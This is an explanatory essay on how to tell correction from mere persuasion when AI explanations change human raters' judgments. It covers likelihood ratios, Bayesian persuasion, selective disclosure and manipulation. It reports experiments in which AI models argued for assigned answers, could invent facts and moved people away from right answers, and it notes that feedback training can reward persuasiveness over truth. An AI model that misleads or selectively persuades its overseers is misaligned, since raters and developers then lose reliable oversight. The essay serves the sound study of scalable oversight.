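# Telling correction apart from persuasion when explanations change human judgments

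## What it means for a changed judgment to have been wrong

People often give an answer, hear an argument against it and change their minds. Sometimes the argument has exposed a mistake, but sometimes it would have persuaded them just as much if their first answer had been right. Telling these cases apart is an old problem in philosophy and rhetoric, and psychologists and economists have studied it more recently. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train and supervise AI systems partly by using the judgments of people who have read those systems' explanations.

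A rater is a person whose evaluations of AI outputs a developer uses to train or test a model. Suppose a rater compares two answers to the same question, A and B, and prefers A. The rater then reads an AI system's fluent explanation of why B is better, finds nothing to object to, and switches to B. The switch alone doesn't show that preferring A was a mistake, because a rater who was right about A might also have switched after reading an equally fluent case for B.

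In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many raters' choices between outputs, fit a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the AI system so that its outputs score well on the second model's predictions. Training therefore rewards whatever persuades raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, and they study AI assistants that help raters check what they are rating.

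Similar situations arise in approval requests, debate and consultancy. In an approval request, an AI agent pauses before an action such as deleting files or making a payment, explains what it intends to do and asks a person to allow it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

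### False, unsupported, or at odds with one's own standards

Calling the rater's first judgment wrong may mean that it was false, that it was poorly supported by what the rater knew at the time, or that it broke a standard the rater accepted. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* explains why most philosophers now accept that a person can have good reasons for a false belief. Its example is a physicist of the late 1700s who accepted Newton's mechanics. The belief was false, but Newton's arguments and the agreement of other physicists supported it. Raters can be in the same position. Suppose answer A gives the opening hours listed on a library's website, and the explanation for answer B points out that the library changed its hours this morning. A rater who preferred A before reading the explanation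 was wrong but had good reasons, so dropping that preference doesn't mean they had reasoned badly.

A belief can also be poorly supported but true. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because they read it in a horoscope has a true belief and a bad reason for it. If they sincerely trust horoscopes, the belief does not even violate a standard they accept. A critic who discredited the horoscope would be right about the reason, but if the person dropped the belief in response, they would give up a true belief.

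The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an example in which a person's attitudes break a standard of coherence even though each attitude is acceptable on its own. A shopper intends to go to the supermarket, believes on good evidence that this requires getting on a bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. We can suppose that the belief is true. The shopper's reasons permit the trip but don't require it, so they also permit staying off the bike. Some philosophers dispute the example because they hold that forming the intention to shop changes the shopper's reasons, so that those reasons no longer permit staying off the bike.

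Whichever side is right, finding that attitudes conflict does not show which one should be given up. The shopper can get on the bike or give up the trip. The same encyclopedia entry describes a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that he is inconsistent but disagree about which belief he should drop. An explanation that shows that a rater is inconsistent therefore does not, by that alone, show that the rater's original judgment was wrong. A rater who believes that the shorter of two accurate answers is better, but preferred the longer one, can switch answers or decide that the rule was too crude. When the statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choice between gambles broke an axiom he accepted, he kept the axiom and reversed the choice.

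Some questions, such as what the library's hours are, have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone knows independently of how anyone reacts to the argument. When a rater compares two poems or two pieces of advice on a quarrel, there may be no ground truth. An observer can then assess only how well the judgment is supported and how well it fits the rater's standards.

### Revision, persuasion and correction

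A revision is any change of judgment after a message, whatever caused it. Persuasion is a revision that the message caused, and the word implies nothing about truth or fairness. A correction is a revision that removes an error in the earlier judgment because the message gave a good reason to revise.

People in experiments rarely change their answers without being persuaded, but some do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI system's suggestion and then decided again. In 0.68% of cases, they switched to the opposite answer even though the system had agreed with them. Second thoughts or accidental responses are more likely to have caused these switches than the suggestion.

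By the definitions above, every correction is also a case of persuasion, since it works through a message that changes someone's mind. Everyday speech tends to contrast the two, with teachers correcting and salesmen persuading. In Plato's *Gorgias* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates gets Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, to agree that a teacher of arithmetic persuades pupils as well as instructing them. They then distinguish persuasion that produces knowledge from persuasion that produces belief without knowledge. Correction does not require knowledge in Socrates' sense, because a good reason can fall short of certainty. His argument still implies that a message's power to change minds counts neither for nor against it.

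Correction requires both a better judgment and a better reason for it. Gorgias boasts that he visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and used rhetoric alone to persuade them to take medicine when the doctor could not. If the medicine was right for them, the patients made a better choice, but nothing in the boast suggests that they had a better reason for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a similar conversation, in which a human adviser persuades a participant of the correct answer with mistaken reasoning. The participant's answer improved, but the change doesn't count as a correction because the reasoning behind it was wrong.

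Someone can also have an excellent reason to abandon a true belief. Suppose a person looks at a normally reliable clock and believes that it is three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock has stopped. A friend who mentions that the clock has stopped gives them such a reason.

### Four outcomes and what their total conceals

When a question has a ground truth, there are four possible outcomes for a person who answers it, reads a message and answers again. The answer stays right, stays wrong, changes from wrong to right (a corrective change), or changes from right to wrong (a misleading change). These labels depend only on the outcome, so a change from wrong to right counts as corrective even if bad reasoning led to it.

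Research on reliance, meaning following an AI system's advice whether right or wrong, has its own names for the four outcomes when person and system disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls them, in the same order as above, correct self-reliance, incorrect self-reliance, correct AI reliance and over-reliance.

Jones and colleagues' first experiment shows why the four need separate counts. They gave 123 psychology students thirty two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then had each student discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to invent information, so the set-up was in effect consultancy. In the last conversation, the model always opposed the student's first answer. Afterwards, 79% of students had adopted the model's answer. Students' accuracy was 51% before that conversation and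 47% after it.

The published percentages are consistent with 120 final conversations, split as shown in the "observed" column below. The other two columns have the same first answers and the same total of 95 changes, but one shows the most favourable distribution of those changes that is arithmetically possible, and the other shows the least favourable.

| Outcome | Observed by Jones and colleagues | Most favourable split | Least favourable split |
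|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 11 | 25 | 0 |
| Stays wrong | 14 | 0 | 25 |
| Corrective change | 45 | 59 | 34 |
| Misleading change | 50 | 36 | 61 |
| **All changes** | **95** | **95** | **95** |
| **Right afterwards** | **56 (47%)** | **84 (70%)** | **34 (28%)** |

The number of changes is the sum of corrective and misleading changes. The gain in accuracy is the number of corrective changes minus the number of misleading ones, divided by the number of people. Here that is (45 − 50) / 120, a loss of about four percentage points. The same total of 95 changes could also produce a large gain or a large loss, depending on how many were corrective.

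The 79% is high partly because the researchers chose, for the last conversation, a question the student had been unsure about. Average confidence was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance. People would presumably change firmer opinions less often, but the arithmetic would be the same.

Spillner and colleagues found fewer changes and a better result. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, and the AI system's suggestion was right in 11 of 15 cases. When the system disagreed with them, participants switched 42.9% of the time, and accuracy over all cases rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. They switched more often when the system was right (48% of disagreements) than when it was wrong (34%). But a participant who had copied every suggestion without reading anything would have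 scored about 73%. Even a real gain in accuracy may therefore come more from following a good adviser than from understanding the reasons.

Despite this, researchers often report the bare rate of switching. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice and found that eight reported this rate. They object that it doesn't show whether people were right to switch. Twenty of the 22 studies recorded a first answer before giving the advice, which is necessary for counting the four outcomes.

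*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared raters who worked alone with raters who saw three candidate answers, each with a short AI-written rationale. When the most common answer of three raters was scored, overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without the rationales and 61.7% with them, because a gain on some questions offset a loss on others. On questions the AI model had got wrong by itself, accuracy was 36.7% without the rationales and 20.6% with them. On questions the model had got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the rationales. These figures compare conditions and do not follow each person from a first answer to a second, so they cannot show how many raters the rationales would have moved in each direction.

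None of these counts shows whether a particular rater who switched from A to B was wrong to choose A. The switch only makes an earlier error more or less probable, depending on how often people switch when they were right and how often they switch when they were wrong.

### New facts and new reasoning

An explanation may tell the rater something new, like the change in the library's hours, or it may only reorganise what the rater already knew, for instance by pointing out that A's opening paragraph contradicts its last one, when the rater had read both. New facts can overturn a judgment that was well supported until the rater learned them. If a sound argument overturns the judgment without any new facts, the information the rater already had counted against A, so the preference for A lacked support from the start.

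*Fact-Free Learning*, by Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, argues that a message can teach people something without giving them new facts. People can be surprised by a regularity in things they have known for years, partly because such regularities are hard to find. Suppose a table records thirty features of each past case, and the task is to find a few that together predict the outcome well. There are 142,506 ways to choose just five of the thirty. The economists prove that the general problem, finding a small set of variables that reaches a given level of fit, is computationally hard. Testing a set that somebody else proposes, however, takes one calculation. An explanation can therefore give readers the result of a search they could never have done themselves, and they may then see that their earlier judgment was poorly supported, even though they had not been careless.

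Rearranging familiar material can just as easily mislead people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions and had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against the plausibility of a correct and an incorrect answer to each. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs. The researchers note that such arguments in principle add no new evidence; they draw attention to circumstances that would matter if they held. People rated plausibility from 1 to 5. Arguments against correct answers lowered the average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on the other, while arguments for incorrect answers raised it by nearly half a point on both. These shifts are large for questions that adults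 can answer unaided. However, different people gave the ratings with and without arguments, so the shifts are differences between groups and don't show how many individuals changed their judgments.

Most explanations mix facts with reasoning, and the facts may be false. A rater who can't check them can hardly tell a fact that is new to them from an invented one. The AI system's preference for B is also information, which is useful if the system is reliable but worthless if someone told it to argue for B.

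Jain and colleagues varied how much help an AI assistant gave people who were checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, verdict and confidence, and did better when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. In a combined system, where the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest, accuracy was 91.3% when those people had the evidence and 89.3% when they had no help. Showing only the evidence suits fact-checking because the checker usually lacks evidence. Someone assessing a long proof may already have every premise on the page and need help with the steps between them.

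## How strongly a change of mind points to an earlier error

A revision is evidence about the answer a person gave up, much as a positive medical test is evidence of a disease. A test that comes out positive for sick and healthy people alike carries no information, and neither does a revision that people make just as readily when they were right. The likelihood ratio of a revision is how often people revise when they were wrong, divided by how often they revise when they were right. Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates evidence to belief, then gives the strength of the evidence:

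odds of an earlier error, given the revision = odds of an error beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose 100 people choose between two answers and 70 of them choose the right one. Everyone then hears a case against their own answer. Of the 30 who were wrong, 60% revise, which is 18 people. Of the 70 who were right, 20% revise, which is 14 people. So 32 people revise, and 18 of them (56%) had been wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds of an error were 30 to 70 and the likelihood ratio is 60% / 20% = 3, so the odds that someone who revises had been wrong are 90 to 70.

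The table compares this case with one in which the argument is more persuasive and moves 60% of both groups.

| | 60% of the wrong and 20% of the right revise | 60% of both groups revise |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Corrective changes | 18 | 18 |
| Misleading changes | 14 | 42 |
| Chance that a person who revised had been wrong | 56% | 30% |
| Chance that a person who did not revise had been wrong | 18% | 30% |
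| Accuracy afterwards | 74% | 46% |

When people who started out wrong and people who started out right revise at the same rate, a person who revised is no more likely to have been wrong than anybody else. Yet both arguments lead to 18 corrective changes, so a study that followed only the people who started out wrong would find no difference between the arguments.

The final conversations in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which GPT-4.5 always opposed the student's first answer, resemble the right-hand column. In these conversations, 76% of the students who had been wrong revised their answers, as did 82% of those who had been right. The ratio is 0.93, and the difference could be due to chance. Among those who revised, 47% had been wrong, compared with 49% of all the students, so a change of mind was almost no evidence of whether the first answer had been wrong.

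### When revising raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of people who start out right, *b* the rate at which people revise if they were wrong, and *h* the rate at which they revise if they were right. With two possible answers, corrective changes add (1 − *a*) × *b* to accuracy and misleading changes subtract *a* × *h*. Accuracy therefore rises only if

*b* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is the odds that a person was right to begin with. In the example, those odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, so a likelihood ratio of 3 meets the condition, but a ratio of 1 does not. When the condition holds, a person who revised is also more likely than not to have been wrong at first.

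The threshold rises steeply as people get better at the task, from 9 when 90% start out right to 19 when 95% do. If 90 of the 100 people had started out right and revised at the same rates as before (60% and 20%), accuracy would have fallen to 78%, and only a quarter of those who revised would have been wrong at first. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in language models that reconsider their own answers, where a small rate of harmful changes can cancel a much larger rate of helpful ones. An argument that helps beginners may therefore harm experts, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both groups.

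Tang and Lin (2026) derived this condition in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* and tested AI models against it. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts. The researchers then told each model, without giving a reason, that another assistant specializing in the field disagreed. Accuracy fell for all five, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points, although every model gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The two open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave up wrong answers four to six times as readily as right ones, but this ratio was still about 20% below what they needed to avoid losing accuracy. Most of the commercial models had ratios between 1.1 and 2.9 but needed roughly 5 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8, which was included in a smaller test, was the only model to exceed its required ratio and the only one whose accuracy did not fall.

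Accuracy before and after a revision is not enough to determine the likelihood ratio. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows this using other researchers' published results for GPT-4. The model solved 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. That net loss of eight could mean that it corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or that it corrected all nine and spoiled 17. The likelihood ratio could therefore be anything from 0 to about 11, which is below the break-even value of 21.

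With more than two possible answers, the two uses of the ratio require different counts. Someone who moves from one wrong answer to another has revised after an error, so the move counts when estimating how likely a reviser is to have been wrong. But it doesn't improve accuracy, so it must be left out of *b* in the condition above.

### Why the ratio belongs to a procedure

The same argument, even a good one, can have a high ratio in one setting and a low one in another, depending on why the person heard it rather than a different argument.

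In the worked example, everybody heard a case against their answer. An adviser that argues for the answer it has judged correct will oppose only the people who answered differently. If it is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person is, it will oppose 80% of the people who are wrong and 20% of those who are right, so its disagreement already has a likelihood ratio of 4. If people changed their answers equally often when opposed, whether they were right or wrong, their revisions would also have a ratio of 4, entirely because of the adviser's accuracy.

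This explains why accuracy rose in the graduation experiment by Spillner and colleagues, even though participants' switching rates of 48% and 34% give a ratio of only 1.4 and their initial accuracy seems to require 1.9. The published rates imply that participants were wrong in roughly 64% of their disagreements with the system. Their odds of having been right in those cases were therefore only about 0.6, so a ratio of 1.4 was more than enough to raise accuracy.

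Students who discuss questions with a neighbour show the same effect. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 students in six university classes who answered multiple-choice questions, talked to a partner and answered again. After the discussion, 28% of wrong answers became right and 5% of right answers became wrong, a ratio of more than 5. The ratio is this high partly because a student who is right will often have a partner who agrees, and so will hear no case for changing. Where partners disagreed, 42% of wrong answers became right and 21% of right answers became wrong, a ratio of 2. That is still slightly above the break-even ratio of about 1.9, given that the students had been right 65% of the time before the discussion.

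The ratio also depends on what the speaker left out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, its value as evidence depends on whether the salesman could have found an equally favorable chart for a worse furnace.

How a consideration is selected can greatly affect how strongly it should change a rater's mind. Suppose that ten considerations bear on a rater's choice between A and B. Each favours B with a probability of 60% if B is better and 20% if A is better, independently of the others. The rater thinks there is a 30% chance that B is better. If the rater learns one consideration picked at random and it favours B, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the chance that B is better rises to 56%. Now suppose that an advocate for B searches all ten and presents one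 that favours B, which may be the same true statement the rater would have read in the random case. The advocate will almost certainly find one if B is better, but will also find one 89% of the time if A is better. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.12, and the chance that B is better rises only to 32%.

Economists have studied when listeners can protect themselves by treating silence as bad news. Suppose a seller's product has a grade from 1 to 10 that buyers could verify. If buyers assume that an undisclosed grade is average, a seller with a 10 will disclose it. The average among silent sellers then falls, so a seller with a 9 also does better by disclosing, and so on until only the worst sellers stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) explain in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that it fails if buyers think a silent seller might have no information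 to disclose, or if disclosure is costly. Sellers then disclose only grades above some threshold.

Buyers must also draw the inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants who held information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the participants on the other side were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who reads a single explanation gets no such feedback, and usually can't tell what the writer knew and omitted.

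Finally, the ratio depends on who receives the explanation. Reitich gave one AI model's worked solutions to another model solving the same 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama 3.2 received solutions from a Mistral model, it repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, a ratio of about 1.5, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the Mistral model received the same kind of help from Llama, it repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, a ratio of about 14, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Reitich concludes that such rates describe a particular operation on particular tasks with particular inputs, not fixed properties of a model.

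### Running the argument in both directions

The ratio compares two rates, so an experiment has to measure both. The direct way is to ask people questions with known correct answers, record their first answers, and have an advocate argue against each one, right or wrong. The share of wrong answers people give up is *b*, and the share of right answers they give up is *h*. An experiment that presents only the case for the truth measures *b* alone. It might show that a clear explanation corrects 60% of wrong answers, but not whether an equally clear explanation of the wrong answer would make people give up 60% of their right ones.

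The advocates on the two sides must be equally skilled and have the same time, information and freedom to select or invent facts. If researchers write the true explanations carefully and the false ones carelessly, people will reject the false ones for being badly written, and the ratio will look better than it is. Using one AI model with the same instructions on both sides is a convenient way to keep skill equal. Any remaining difference is the truth advantage, meaning how much better equally skilled advocates do when their claim is true. Experiments disagree about its size.

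Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use the same comparison to test procedures people use to supervise AI systems. Their measure, the agent score difference, is how much more a procedure rewards truth-telling than deception. It is a better guide than how persuasive honest systems are, because a procedure that rewards honest and deceptive systems equally gives the supervisor no protection against deception.

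The test can still be partly applied when nobody knows the right answer. Advocates can argue for B to the people who chose A, and for A to the people who chose B. If 60% of each group switches, the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever answer is right, so a switch on this question is no evidence of an earlier error. If 60% abandon A and only 20% abandon B, the ratio is 3 if B is right and one third if A is right. This imbalance is evidence for B only if true answers are generally easier to argue for on questions of this kind, and checking that requires similar questions with known answers.

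Rates from known questions apply to new questions only if the new ones are similar. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, rates from one sample predicted accuracy well on a second sample with the same mix of problems. When the mix changed, a single overall rate could fail, and separate rates for simpler and more complex problems did better on average. A known question can have more than one right answer, as long as the standard for judging answers is checkable and stays the same throughout. For example, many different programs can do the same job, and a researcher can count how many pass a fixed set of tests before and after a revision.

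Testing a procedure in both directions is different from letting one person hear both sides. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in a paper on competition between persuaders, note a long tradition in law and politics of holding that competition brings out more information. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), however, concluded in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a well-informed decision maker who understands the parties' motives may not need competition. For one who lacks that understanding, competition is not generally enough, although strongly opposed interests can help.

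In the model of Kartik and colleagues, a decision maker can even end up worse off with two advocates than with one, including when the two want opposite outcomes. Advocates in the model cannot lie, but disclosing evidence has a cost. An advocate with moderately good evidence expects an informative opponent to move the decision maker's belief closer to the truth anyway, so disclosing becomes less worthwhile. Each advocate therefore discloses less when the other discloses more.

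### A rational judge and a chosen investigation

The problem would remain even if the listener reasoned better. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who reasons perfectly, knows exactly how a prosecutor selected the evidence, and still convicts as many innocent people as guilty ones.

A judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Without further evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He can choose which investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

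If the prosecutor chose an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants. His best choice is one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly calculates a 50% chance of guilt. Conviction and acquittal are then equally good to her, and the model assumes that she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, half of whom are innocent.

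The judge's average belief has not moved. In 60% of cases she thinks guilt is 50% likely, in the other 40% she is certain of innocence, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% is the 30% she began with. Her average belief would stay the same under any investigation, because if she expected every possible result to make her more confident of guilt, she would already have reason to be more confident. The prosecutor controls how her beliefs spread around that average. She acquits at any belief below 50%, so he loses no more convictions when a result makes her certain of innocence than when it leaves her just under 50%. Results that lower her belief to 0% allow others to raise it to exactly 50%, where she convicts, while the average stays at 30%. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as pooling innocent defendants with guilty ones, while keeping enough guilty ones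 in the pool for the judge to convict.

The judge's starting verdict, acquittal, is right for 70 of the 100 defendants. She changes it for all 30 of the guilty and for three sevenths of the innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3, or 2.33, which is exactly the break-even value in the improvement condition. Afterwards she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, so her accuracy is still 70 out of 100, although the prosecutor has gone from no convictions to 60.

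Because the judge updates correctly and knows how the investigation works, the prosecutor cannot make her verdicts less accurate on average. If she wrongly believed that the investigation incriminated only 10% of innocent defendants, she would put the chance of guilt after an incriminating result at 81%. The prosecutor could then use a test that incriminated everybody, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. A rater reading an AI system's explanation is usually closer to the misinformed judge, since the rater rarely knows how the system chose what to include.

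The rule about averages also gives a way to detect faulty updating. Listeners who know that an advocate's side was assigned without regard to the truth should hardly move towards that side on average. In the final conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiment, the model's answer was right only about half the time, but students moved an average of 33 points towards it, on a scale where 100 points separates certainty in one answer from certainty in the other. The students did not know how the researchers had assigned the answers, and some had just seen the model be right four times in a row, so many of them may have responded sensibly to what they knew. But students who knew the procedure would have had no reason to move so far.

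### One person with a good argument

All of these numbers describe groups, and a person who has just read a convincing argument may reasonably ask why other people's errors are relevant. If the argument is that answer A contradicts itself, whether that is true doesn't depend on how other readers fared. Likewise, a valid proof remains valid even if most people who read similar proofs are misled.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), distinguishes direct from indirect justification, which shows how much of this objection is right. A listener has direct justification for a conclusion if they can tell that the premises are true and support it. Justification is indirect if the listener infers from the way a speaker argues, for example from rebuttals that the opponent never answers, that the speaker probably knows the subject better. A reader who has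 located the contradiction in A has direct justification and doesn't need to know how often other readers go wrong. But a reader who merely found the explanation expert and hard to fault is relying on a sign of reliability, which is weaker the more often it accompanies false conclusions.

People who have been misled often also believe they checked the argument. This may or may not give a particular person reason to discount an argument, but researchers can at least fit the rates to that person better. They can calculate the ratio separately for people who could restate the argument, or for people who caught the mistakes in deliberately flawed arguments. If the ratio is much higher in such a group, its members' revisions deserve more weight than the overall ratio would justify.

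A developer who sees only that a rater switched from A to B is in a weaker position than the rater, because the developer doesn't know the rater's reasons. Goldman, in his analysis of agreement among experts, calls someone a non-discriminating reflector of another person if they are just as likely to follow that person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. They might agree 80% of the time or only 40%, but as long as the rate is the same for true and false opinions, their agreement adds no evidence that the opinion is true. If raters follow an AI system's explanations in this way, a developer who already knows that the system prefers B learns nothing more about whether B is better when a thousand raters come to prefer it too.

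## Being moved by reasons and being moved by something else

One proposal separates correction from mere persuasion by how a rater came to change their mind. The change is a correction if the rater weighed the reasons in the explanation, and mere persuasion if the rater responded to something else, such as the AI system's reputation or the length of its answer. If this were right, an observer could judge a change of mind by how it happened, even on questions where nobody knows the correct answer.

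### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the best-known theory of this difference, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. People who elaborate a lot take the "central route", in which their own thoughts about the arguments determine whether they change their minds. People who elaborate little take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Thinking takes effort, so the route depends on whether people have the motive and the ability to think. Someone with nothing at stake, or with a distracting task to do, will rely more on cues.

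Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording that argued for a new rule requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things. They told half the students that the university might change its rules the following year, and the other half that any change was ten years away. They attributed the recording either to a class at a local high school or to a national commission under a Princeton professor. And they used either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, in messages of equal length. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam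 and now had a prestigious academic job.

The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam afterwards, in standard deviations, with higher numbers being more favourable. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
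| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the change was a year away, attitudes were about 1.1 higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, but only 0.1 higher with the expert source than with the high-school class. When it was ten years away, the differences were about 0.3 for the arguments and 0.7 for the source. Weak arguments may have caused part of the effect by putting students off, since several groups ended up less favourable than the students who heard nothing.

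People can evidently respond to the content of arguments when they have a reason to pay attention. But the experiment doesn't show that paying attention brought anyone closer to the truth, partly because of how the researchers chose the arguments. They pretested the arguments on other people and called an argument strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly counterarguments. "Strong" therefore means convincing to the people in the pretest, and a fallacy that most of them failed to spot would have counted as strong. The weak arguments were also weak by ordinary standards, since one friend's career is poor evidence for an exam policy. But students couldn't check the statistics in the strong arguments while listening, and invented figures would presumably have persuaded them just as well.

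It can also be hard to tell which route somebody took. Chaiken (1980) had found that people with a stake in the issue were influenced more by the number of arguments, and people without one more by the speaker's likeability. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice that a message has many arguments without evaluating them, so the number may itself be a cue. They kept the number fixed, but could not fully separate the effect of the arguments from that of the source. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, compared with 4.9 for weak arguments. That gap is more than twice the one between the ratings for the supposed experts (6.8) and the high-school class (5.7). Some students may have agreed because good arguments made the speaker seem knowledgeable.

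Other critics have questioned the role of personal relevance, which psychologists call involvement. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, criticise how different research traditions have defined it. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* notes that theorists generally expect people with a stake in the outcome to weigh arguments without much bias, but that tests of this had given "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that such people weigh arguments this way only when they have few existing ideas about the topic. If so, a rater with settled views could think hard about an explanation and still judge it one-sidedly.

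Relying on a cue can be reasonable. A patient who accepts a diagnosis because the doctor is a specialist has a good reason, although it is indirect in Alvin Goldman's sense. People can therefore change their minds for good or bad reasons on either the central or the peripheral route.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Philosophers have approached the same contrast by asking how a speaker treats a listener. They usually distinguish manipulation from coercion on one side and from rational persuasion on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups:

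- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation influences people without engaging their reasoning, or by interfering with it. Rational persuasion gives them reasons to assess.
- **Trickery.** Manipulation leads people into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or some other faulty state of mind. Rational persuasion offers reasons that really are good, or that the speaker at least believes to be good.
- **Pressure.** Manipulation makes refusal unpleasant, for example through nagging or sulking, but stops short of coercion. Rational persuasion attaches no such cost to disagreement.

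True but selectively chosen facts are a hard case for all three. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she leaves them out. Everything she tells him is accurate and relevant, and she believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob, who would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant.

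An emotional appeal may look non-rational but can still help someone see what matters. Suppose a smoker who already knows the statistics sees a photograph of a diseased lung, gets frightened and quits. The photograph adds no new information, but it draws attention to a real danger, and few people would call it manipulative.

If bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then neither case qualifies, because Bob thinks about Anna's arguments and the smoker thinks about the danger. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as hidden influence. That definition covers Anna's omission, which Bob doesn't notice, and excludes the photograph, whose purpose is obvious. But it also excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are equally obvious and which most people consider manipulative. A broader definition includes any non-rational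 influence on deliberation. It covers the photograph if fear is non-rational. If fear can be a rational response, applying the definition requires a way to tell acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is close to the original question.

The trickery account handles the photograph better. Fear in proportion to a danger is not faulty, whereas the same photograph on a harmless product would frighten people without cause. Anna's case is less clear. In some versions of the account, a state of mind is faulty only if the speaker regards it as faulty, and Anna thinks the belief she is leading Bob towards is true. Other versions use an objective standard, so the verdict may depend on whether she is right about abortion. Her omission fits the account better if we consider what Bob believes about the conversation. Breakey observes that people who argue for a view typically present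 themselves as giving a complete case. If Bob believes Anna has given one, he is mistaken, and she has encouraged the mistake.

The pressure account covers neither case, since Bob and the smoker face no penalty for remaining unconvinced. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, while others doubt that any definition can cover every example.

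Even a satisfactory definition of manipulation would assess the speaker's conduct, and a listener can reach a false conclusion even when the speaker behaves well. On Breakey's definition, Anna does not manipulate Bob if the facts about fetal development never occur to her, although Bob may hear the same words and reach the same conclusion either way. By the same definition, lawyers do not manipulate jurors who know that each side omits unhelpful evidence, although the jurors may still reach the wrong verdict. A judge in consultancy who knows the procedure is in a similar position.

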